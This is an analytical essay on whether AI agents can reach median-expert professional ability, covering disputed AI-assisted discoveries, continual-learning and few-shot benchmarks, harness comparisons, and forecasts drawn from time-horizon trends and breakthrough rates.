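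This is the most direct test of whether agents can do ordinary research from start to finish, but two papers are a small sample. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions. If the judges applied a similar standard, two typical human papers would both be rejected 56% of the time (0.75 squared). The judges had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been unusually hard to please. The reasons for rejection are more informative than the verdicts. As Buntz described the experiment, the agents kept pursuing weak hypotheses. An agent can see at once that its code is wrong when it crashes, but no program could have checked whether a hypothesis was weak.

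The enzyme dispute is about novelty and credit. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the finding could be correct and still be weak evidence of Claude's originality, because some of it was in the material the model received. A proof checker such as Lean couldn't settle the dispute, because it can't detect where an idea came from. Someone would have to compare what the group gave Claude with what Claude produced.

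In November, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, made a more ambitious claim in physics. He posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. He worked on it with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to VentureBeat, he claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies, as well as a known formula for black hole entropy and a correction to it.

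These agreements are encouraging, but any serious theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce the same results. Chandrasekaran and Astra also knew the target formulas in advance, so they could have kept changing the theory until it fitted. An experiment could provide a stricter test, but effects of quantum gravity are extremely hard to measure. The preprint covers only space without matter, so the headlines asking whether Astra had found a "Theory of Everything" went well beyond what it claims. Physicists have not verified the claim, and some dispute it.

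Another physics result from the same month had a narrower aim and was checked better. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with Astra on how to define the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points instead of in continuous space. Craig supplied a strategy, and Astra led the detailed proof work. The problem matters to physicists but is mathematical, so they could write parts of the proof in Lean. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

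This pattern is unsurprising given the formula for checkers. Suppose a model produces 100 gravity theories and one is right. If expert readers accept even 5% of the wrong ones, they will accept about five wrong theories and at most one right one. So we should expect results in mathematics to come first even if the models were equally good at mathematics and science. The shortage of confirmed results in physics and biology is good evidence that developers can't yet get reliable discoveries from models in those fields, but only weak evidence that the models lack scientific ability.

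### Do language models only recombine?

People who say that language models only recombine can mean several things, and the results affect each differently.

Language models can produce solutions that are not in their training data, which contained no proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When the Clay Institute announced its prizes in 2000, the mathematician Alain Connes called such problems "totally inaccessible to computers", but a computer has now supplied much of the solution to one of them.

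A more careful version of the objection accepts that models combine known ideas in new ways but denies that they do anything more. The quasi-Riemann proof fits this description. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that it used many things people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that the Riemann proof is completely different, though a proper reading may change that. But people also prove most theorems by combining known ideas. Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields Medal winner, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Such a connection would itself combine known ideas. If combining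 known ideas can prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, being limited to it is unlikely to keep a model from matching the median accountant.

The strongest version of the objection is that models never create a new concept, in the way that Riemann created the question Claude helped to answer. The proofs don't refute this. Mathematicians may yet find new concepts in the Riemann proof, or only clever uses of old ones. Tao has been sceptical about how much such work teaches people and has compared it to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. But he had suggested in October that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not come before 2050, so even well-informed guesses about what these models can't do deserve some caution. This version of the objection also sets a standard close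 to Hassabis's Einstein test, which very few professionals would pass.

A narrower and stronger objection is that models do original work only when they have a checkable goal and a person has chosen the problem. Each of the major proofs had a definite target. Alpöge chose both his problem and his approach, and Craig brought a strategy. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had the vaguer goal of doing a good piece of research, and they did the programming but failed at the research.

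Claude's summer result is a partial exception. Sumner chose the problem, but Claude went on to prove something he hadn't asked for, proposed writing it up, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic's mathematicians worked out what the result meant. So Claude could recognise that an unplanned result was worth keeping, at least when it was close to a famous question, but this is a small part of choosing one's own problems.

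Needing a person to choose the problem matters less for the median-expert threshold than for research. An accountant's clients decide what needs doing, and a claims handler's work arrives in a queue. Most professionals have to choose an approach, but it is usually a standard one, unlike Alpöge's.

Whether the goal has to be checkable matters more, since few professions have anything like Lean. Models can do good work without an automatic checker, as GPT-5.2 showed by beating professionals in most comparisons on GDPval, where people judged the results. The need for a checker is more plausible for long and unfamiliar work, in which an agent has to notice for itself that it is on the wrong track. Understanding AI suggests that AI could solve the toughest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be tested with a proof checker, and an agent can't make thousands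 of attempts if its mistakes only show up at the wedding.

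## What agents still lack, and whether present methods can supply it

People who doubt that present methods can produce a human-expert-level agent usually point to abilities needed for long jobs. A wedding planner, for example, has to remember what the couple asked for months earlier, learn how the venue works, and notice when the caterer has misunderstood something. In April, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* adds generalisation, learning from video, learning from little data, and planning at several levels of detail. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of the problems it lists.

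That claim is now too strong. Working out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles used to be a standard example of what models lacked, but after the ARC-AGI results of 2026 it no longer is. The abilities still in dispute are continual learning, lasting memory, reliability over days, visual and spatial skill, knowing when one is wrong, and learning from few examples. Researchers have tested some of these much better than others.

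### Learning on the job

A model's knowledge is spread across its parameters, so training it on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain avoids this partly by dividing the work between two regions, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly.

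IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three established remedies for forgetting: replaying old material during new training, protecting the parameters that matter most for old skills, and adding capacity for new skills. Google's Nested Learning instead uses a network whose parts update at different speeds. Its prototype did better than a standard network at language modelling and common-sense reasoning, but Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, says the results don't solve forgetting. He also sees a commercial obstacle, because customers' trust depends on a model behaving consistently, and a model that kept learning might behave differently for each customer.

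Updating the parameters may not be necessary if the model can learn from its context window. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) compared the two routes on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model worked through four series of related tasks, 109 in all, such as fixing bugs in one code repository or repairing queries to one database. It was scored on each task before it could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory, 49.4% with records of earlier attempts in its context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated its parameters. Context alone supplied about nine tenths of the gain. However, it also often led the model to stop inspecting the current task and checking its work, habits that reinforcement learning partly restored.

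This result is encouraging for people who think notes will be enough, but the test conditions were favorable. The model made 16 attempts at a time, and an automatic grader marked each one. A claims handler gets one attempt at a claim and may never learn whether the decision was right.

*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes how AI companies might do without parameter updates. New employees often take six months to become productive, so perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context window. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. A transcript of someone talking the whole time, at 150 words a minute, would be 9 million words or roughly 12 million tokens, which is 12 times the window of Claude Fable 5.2. A window that size doesn't look out of reach, although screens and pictures would add a lot. The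 model would also have to use that much material well, and Hassabis complains that assistants lose track of information even in large windows.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this kind of learning on professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five linked assignments from one job, and the agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that a chip team has missed, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, patch the design, review its security and write a notice to customers. The agent keeps its notes throughout, but its parameters stay fixed. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, completed 42.2% of the assignments with one submission each, and 47.7% when it could revise a failed submission after a hint. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

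The 47.7% understates how well the agent did, because every assignment after a failure also counts as failed. Opus 5 reached 378 assignments and passed 286, or 76%. To pass an assignment, it had to satisfy every item on a checklist, with an average of 27 items per assignment. If the items were independent, a 76% pass rate would mean it satisfied about 99% of them. We don't know how many professionals would do better under this rule.

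The result also doesn't show how much the agent learned. That would require a second run in which the tester wipes the agent's memory before each task. *AgentStream* (2026) builds its measure on this comparison:

$$\Delta = \text{score with experience kept} - \text{score with experience wiped}$$

A negative $\Delta$ means earlier experience hurts performance. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes the same comparison on five series of 100 tasks. The exam would need a run of this kind to isolate learning, according to its own paper.

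### Learning from a few examples

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little experience to learn something. For example, *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* notes that people can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, or learn the basics of a new job. Patel estimates that models in training are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people. But developers pay for training once and then use the model billions of times, so he thinks sample efficiency within a session matters more.

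*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 20 new text games whose hidden rules often defy common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times, keeping whatever their harness saved from earlier attempts. Between 21 and 30 college students also tried each game.

| Player | Average of best scores | Average of all scores | Gain from early to late rounds |
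|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| Top three students on each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Top five students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best people still outperform the agents. Those people did score higher, but they were chosen after the results were known, which favors people who got lucky, while each agent's score is an average of several trials. Opus 5.5 beat the average of the top three of more than 20 students, so it must be well ahead of the median student. On short text games, at least, ordinary people no longer have an advantage in learning from a few examples.

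The improvement did come from experience. Opus 5 got slightly worse over time (−5.1 points) in a plain harness that wiped its memory between rounds, but gained 11.4 points when the harness kept complete records. The agents still learned differently from people. They repeated similar sequences of moves more often, and after a bad round they reached a new personal best 22% of the time, compared with 33% for the top students. Some also learned what had worked without learning why. When the characters or layout changed but the underlying rule didn't, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast as before, while Opus 5 slowed only a little.

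### Lasting memory and work that takes days

An agent working on a long task has to decide what information to keep. In one of Li and colleagues' games, players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the agent's memory system made a rule against trying many others, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the raw records beat every method that summarised them. With Opus 5, two of the summarising methods had better average and peak scores than the raw records, so it isn't clear which approach is best.

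None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether an agent can hold a job. Opus 5's better attempt at the *Continual Learning Exam* took 59 hours of running time, or half an hour per task. The evidence on longer work is thin and mixed. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did poorly on six-day research projects, while Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic, completed its prototype operating system in eight days. That project may have gone better because programmers can test an operating system as they build it.

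### Seeing, and knowing when one is wrong

The available figures on visual skill are more than a year old. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test on which people average 88.9%. GPT-4o had scored 43.8% about 15 months earlier. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial layouts, the score rose from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the human average. The models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Agents now do much better at design work and at operating a computer, so newer models have probably improved on all three tasks. But Fable 5.2 failed most projects on the Remote Labor Index, where visual work is common.

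The figures on false answers are equally old. GPT-5 answered more than 30% of the questions falsely on SimpleQA, which rewards a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. Claude models of the time gave false answers much less often, but still more often than people.

In the more recent *Continual Learning Exam*, Opus 5 failed the first assignment in 25 of the 120 tasks when it had a single submission, and in 17 when it had a hint and a second submission. The hint named the category in which the work had fallen short, so the agent learned that it was wrong and roughly where. Yet failures fell by only about a third, a rough estimate because the two runs were separate. Better awareness of its own errors would help an agent, but in most of these cases it also couldn't find or repair the fault.

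### How to find the cause of a gap

An agent can fail because the model lacks an ability, because the harness hinders the model, or because developers never found a way to train it on that kind of work. A low score doesn't show which of these is the cause, but a few comparisons can.

| Comparison | If the scores differ a lot | If they hardly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different harness | The model has the ability, and engineering can bring it out | The cause is probably in the model, or nobody has built the right harness |
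| Same harness, newer model | Present training methods are supplying the ability | More of the same training may not help |
| Work with and without automatic checking | Developers need better ways to grade the work | The cause may be a lack of data, a lack of practice, or a missing mechanism |
| Same agent, memory kept or wiped | The agent learns from experience | It doesn't learn, or the tasks don't require it |

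Li and colleagues made the first two comparisons. In OpenCode, an open-source harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average best score of 57.0. Moving Sol to OpenAI's own harness, Codex, raised the score to 74.3. Keeping OpenCode but replacing Sol with the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, raised it to 76.2. Changing the harness therefore improved the score nearly as much as changing the model. Developers train their models to work in their own harnesses, so part of the 17-point gain may come from that training.

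The *Continual Learning Exam* reports a similar result for office work. Six models each ran in two general-purpose harnesses and completed an average of 28.2% of the assignments in one and 16.8% in the other. That difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the better harness. The models clearly had abilities they did not use in the weaker harness. But they failed to complete most assignments even in the better one, so the results don't show that the harness was all they lacked.

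Presenting a problem in a different form can also help show why a model fails. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given text descriptions of the puzzles. The models could do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the pictures.

Models have improved very fast at mathematics and coding, which have automatic checkers, and lag behind in open-ended research, which has none. But they have also improved much more slowly at operating a computer than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether, for example, the right item was ordered from a shop. Patel explains this by arguing that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies. A thousand agents can each have their own copy of a software repository, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising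 on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of popular websites, though this takes a lot of labour. Models also see less good visual material in pretraining, and video fills the context window quickly, so a lack of grindability may be only part of the cause.

If Patel is right, present methods can close many gaps, but each one requires somebody to build a practice environment. Most office work can't be repeated many times for practice. A company can't replay last March a thousand times to see which agent handled its customers best. An agent that learned from a few examples would need less practice, so sample efficiency affects cost as well as ability.

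### Five views of what is missing

Khoja and Hiscott, who wrote with substantial input from Dan Hendrycks, sort advances into three sizes, from smallest to largest: ordinary research and engineering, standard breakthroughs such as the first reasoning models in 2024, and paradigm shifts such as the pretrained networks behind all current language models. They think ordinary work can fix agents' problems with vision, hearing, speed and false answers, and that continual learning needs a breakthrough, but probably only a standard one.

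Evidence since then mostly supports Khoja and Hiscott on the ordinary gaps. They expected better perception to let models solve visual puzzles, and the best ARC-AGI-2 score has since risen from 45% to almost 96%. In a note added to a repost of their essay, Khoja says newer models have made him more confident in his forecast. The blog post *Continual Learning* replies that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while models can't learn continually. That is a good objection to a precise date, because the timing of breakthroughs is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that this breakthrough is far off.

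Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees about much of what is missing but expects it to take longer. In October 2025 he put AGI about a decade away and criticised over-prediction in the industry. He was talking mainly about agents that could work like an employee, and said current agents lacked continual learning and couldn't yet operate a computer well. One can agree with him about what is missing and still doubt his timeline, because progress on these problems has been very uneven. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer operation within a year of his remarks, but there has been no comparable result in continual learning.

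Thane Ruthenis doubts that the gains add up to general ability. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he describes a model's competence as a set of separate points, each surrounded by a small neighbourhood of similar problems. Training adds points, so the model looks more capable, but it still fails at tasks that anyone who could do the neighbouring ones would manage. He expected reinforcement learning to produce reliable tools for particular tasks but to help little where results are hard to check. He also thought that models lose track of a project once it becomes too complex for the patterns they have memorised.

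The best replies came from readers of *A Bear Case*. One expected that training in many environments would teach general skills, such as staying on course through a long task. Ruthenis answered that each extension would require steeply more computing, and that models would never acquire a compact method for working on tasks of any length. Another reader pointed out that progress doesn't need one big idea. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, 21 improvements had together cut the training time by a factor of 15.

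To his credit, Ruthenis made predictions that could fail, and he wrote that "solving" mathematics might invalidate the rest of his argument. Mathematics isn't solved, but Claude supplied key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is much closer than he expected models to get. METR's time horizon rose from one hour for that month's leading model to at least 16 hours about a year later. This counts against his claim that models had made little progress at staying on track, but it doesn't test his claim about computing, because developers don't publish their training costs.

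Gary Marcus makes a related argument from cognitive science. He has held since 1998 that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data. In a lecture reported by R&D World, he says the mind has many parts that work in different ways, whereas a language model does only one of the things a mind does. He favours hybrid systems built from specialised parts, and his favourite example of good AI is AlphaFold 3, which predicts only molecular structures.

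An agent is already a hybrid to some extent, since it can call a calculator, a database or a proof checker. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean, a proof checker that follows rules exactly and does not learn. If such tools supply what Marcus thinks is missing, he could be right about what models lack, and present methods could still be enough. The results on unfamiliar games are harder to reconcile with his view, because the best models did generalise. His claim that models are unreliable has held up better, since Sonnet 5 learned half as fast when only the surface of a game changed.

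Yann LeCun, the founding director of New York University's Center for Data Science, wants to replace language models with world models, which are meant to capture the behavior of the physical world that text leaves out. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes recent work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that keeps adapting while it plans, for example when an object that a robot is handling weighs less than predicted. This work addresses continual learning and planning together, though in robotics.

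Even if physical work doesn't count toward the median-expert threshold, LeCun's objection applies to office work that requires a grasp of physical space, such as architecture and mechanical engineering. The near-chance results on impossible videos supported him in 2025. But a language model can also build a world model when it needs one. Claude did this in the harness by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, where it wrote simulations of the ARC-AGI-3 games. This approach works where a short program can describe the world, as it can for a puzzle game but not for a customer's behavior.

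| Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Khoja and Hiscott: ordinary engineering can largely fix visual puzzles | Supported by ARC-AGI-2, less clear for realistic images |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, in Transformer: continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not so far, since leading products still have fixed parameters |
| Ruthenis: FrontierMath probably beaten by the end of 2025 | Too early for its hardest tier, which fell in September 2026 |
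| Ruthenis: longer reasoning won't lead to mathematics being solved | Looks increasingly doubtful |
| Marcus: GPT-5 will be underwhelming | Many users agreed at its launch |
| Marcus: bigger models and more data are running out of steam | OpenAI's reported loss has fallen faster since early 2026 |
| Karpathy: about a decade | Too early to judge |

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Much of this disagreement depends on what reinforcement learning does to a model. It may teach abilities that pretraining didn't supply, or it may only make the model use its existing abilities more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using a measure called pass@k. The tester lets a model attempt a problem $k$ times and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,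 then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how often a model solves a problem on its first attempt. Pass@$k$ counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds, so a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The reinforcement-trained versions did better with one attempt. With many attempts, the pretrained models caught up and solved some problems that the reinforcement-trained versions couldn't. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement-trained models used only lines of reasoning already present in the pretrained ones.

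In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that worked on the first.

| Attempts allowed | Pretrained model, average of both problems | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
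| 16 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks the model can already do occasionally, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the pretrained model would succeed once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain a success to learn from.

But whether an ability counts as "already present" depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. If a proof would turn up once in $10^{50}$ attempts, nobody would say that the model could find it. Training that raises the rate to one in 100 has added an ability for all practical purposes, and no experiment with a few hundred attempts could detect that the proof was "present" beforehand. When $k$ is large, a model can also succeed by luck.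 A model that guesses among 1,000 possible answers will be right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds with a new experiment. The method uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. This shows that a developer can use methods from the current paradigm to move the limit Yue and colleagues found, though it doesn't refute their finding, since the teacher supplied the new reasoning.

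If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, then pretraining limits what the model can do, and the recent fall in pretraining loss matters more than the number of practice environments. Drawing out those abilities could still be enough for a great deal of professional work, because models have been trained on textbooks that cover the methods of most professions, and small gains in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task 8% of the time, but at 99% per step it finishes 61% of the time.

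If reinforcement learning does add abilities, developers can train a model to do almost any work for which they can build a practice environment and a way to check the results. Progress would then be fastest in fields where models can practise repeatedly and have their attempts checked, and which jobs agents could do next would depend on the cost of building the environments.

Neither answer by itself requires a new kind of system. It is harder to teach an agent a method that nobody has written down, such as how one insurance office settles disputes with its oldest clients. Pretraining can't supply the method, and no developer will build a training environment for it. An agent would have to learn it on the job, either by keeping notes or by updating its parameters.

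## Turning the judgement into dates

An estimate of when agents will match the median expert depends on which view of their present abilities is right. People who think agents already match the expert only have to estimate when companies will use them widely and when stronger systems will follow. If agents still fall short but present methods can close the gap, one can estimate a rough date from measured trends. If closing it requires new breakthroughs, the date depends on how often researchers make them, which is much harder to extrapolate.

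### If agents already meet the threshold

Companies can take years to adopt an ability that already exists. Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* gives a 25% chance that such an AI arrives by 2027 and forecasts its wide use separately. A reader multiplied the two forecasts and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI will replace half of all knowledge-work positions by 2030. That implies only a 25% chance that wide use follows the ability within about three years.

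Checking AI output is one cause of delay. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review took up the time that coding agents saved, so programmers produced more code without finishing more software. Across the economy, AI assisted about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd's *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Most forecasters had expected 4%, so adoption was faster than predicted but still covered a very small share of work.

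Legg expects full AGI, which would match the best human minds, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Someone who accepts that spacing and thinks GPT-6 Astra was minimal AGI in September 2026 should expect full AGI between late 2029 and late 2032.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

The usual way to date the trend case starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If the horizon is $H_0$ now and doubles every $D$ months, it reaches $H_1$ after

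$$D\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H_1}{H_0}\right)$$

months. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to get there.

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different years. METR's figure for 2024 onwards was 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic also says roughly four months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

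The 80% horizon is shorter, so it needs more doublings. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview, which leaves 5.4 doublings.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 16 months (July 2027) |
| 4 months | 14 months (May 2027) | 22 months (January 2028) |
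| 7 months | 24 months (March 2028) | 38 months (May 2029) |

METR published newer results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a task set that includes much longer tasks. Citing figures from The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate models would reach it in the middle of 2027.

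A rise from 16 hours in March to 40 hours for a model released in September would be 1.3 doublings in six months, or one about every four and a half months. But METR's March figure was a lower bound. If Mythos Preview's real horizon was 22 hours, the doubling time was seven months, so these two results can't rule out the slowest row of the table.

The Remote Labor Index, which compares agents with paid people on freelance projects, gives a second trend. The best automation rate was 4.2% in February and 41.3% in November. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.044 to 0.70, doubling four times in nine months. At that rate, the best agent would pass 50% around the end of 2026 and 75% around April 2027. However, the November figure comes from a single news report, and the projects that agents still fail may be harder than the ones they recently learned to do.

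### Why a month-long horizon would not be the threshold

An agent with a 167-hour horizon at 50% success would fail half of its month-long tasks, and the horizon doesn't measure how often experts would fail the same tasks. Most of these are also software tasks that a program can score.

METR's November update shows how much the kind of task matters. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks require judgement that a program can't easily check, as does a lot of professional work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

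The human times in METR's tests may also be too long for a comparison with experts, because they come from generally skilled programmers. Naam notes that a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. A month-long task could then take under half a week for the specialist an employer would assign to it.

Naam's main evidence comes from inside the AI companies. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and unclear requests. Benchmark results imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. If the horizon on real work also doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay the dates in the trend case by only about 20 months, because 33 is about five doublings. Naam's more important claim is that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly, so the gap keeps widening.

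*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks, and these rates allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting METR's curve to each month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
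| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents got much better at tasks they used to fail but barely more reliable on short ones. If these rates continue, OpenAI's agents would complete half of their month-long tasks by about May 2029, but would not complete 80% of them for over 14 years.

The 14-year wait shouldn't be taken seriously as a forecast. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and the wait would fall to a little over four years. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. The 50% result is more reliable, and it suggests that progress on real research work is only slightly slower than on METR's tests but starts from a much lower level.

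### If progress needs a breakthrough

There are reasons to expect that agents need a new method, above all for continual learning, but we can't infer from them when someone will find it. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman tried to estimate a date from the rate of past breakthroughs. Writing in early 2025, he counted one major breakthrough, training models to reason by reinforcement learning, in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and o3. He thought AGI would take several more of the same size. In his slow scenario they come once every few years, and by 2035 AI has changed the world a good deal without transforming it. In his fast scenario they come at least once a year, and even then he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

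If breakthroughs occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least $k$ of them within $t$ years is

$$1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^i e^{-\lambda t}}{i!}$$

For the three years from 2027 to 2029 this gives:

| Average rate | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 26% | 4% | 0.4% |
| One in three years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
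| One a year | 95% | 80% | 58% |

Two people who agree on how often breakthroughs happen can therefore still disagree widely about dates if one thinks agents lack only continual learning and the other thinks they also lack two other things. Newman defines AGI strictly, as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Reaching the median-expert threshold may take fewer breakthroughs.

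Several of his signs of a fast path have since appeared, including very high scores on FrontierMath and continued growth in data centre spending. He also expected a fast path to include a breakthrough in continual learning, which hasn't happened, unless the notes that agents now keep between tasks turn out to be enough.

### Combining the two cases

Someone who doesn't know whether present methods suffice can weight the two cases. Let $c$ be the probability that they do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents then have an 80% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2029. If present methods don't suffice, suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a breakthrough that leads straight to the threshold. The overall probability is

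$$P = 0.8c + (1-c)(1-0.9^3)$$

The second term contains a 27% chance, because three years at 10% each leave a 73% chance of no breakthrough.

| Probability that present methods suffice | By the end of 2029 | If a breakthrough takes two years to become a working agent | If the trend case has a 60% chance instead of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38% | 24% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 45% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 66% | 53% |

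With the first set of assumptions, each ten-point change in $c$ changes the probability by about five points. Even someone who is 80% confident that language models need a breakthrough should put the chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2029 at 38%, unless they think breakthroughs are rarer than these assumptions imply or slow to put into practice. Someone who is 80% confident that present methods are enough should still allow a 31% chance that the threshold won't be reached by then.

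The model leaves out the possibility that agents have already reached the threshold. A reader who gives that a 10% chance, and otherwise puts $c$ at 0.5, should raise the 54% to 58%.

### Computing, power and money

The trend has depended on a huge increase in resources. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind estimates that effective computing for AI, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. According to iXBT's *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarises his essay, computing per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year and the efficiency of training algorithms grew three- to sixfold. Together these give 4.5- to 9-fold growth a year, so growth in spending and other factors must account for the rest.

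If spending stopped growing tomorrow, and the time horizon depends on the logarithm of effective computing, a doubling time of four months would lengthen to between 4.2 and 6.1 months. The real slowdown would probably be worse, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that also need computing. Still, a company whose budget could no longer grow would keep making progress.

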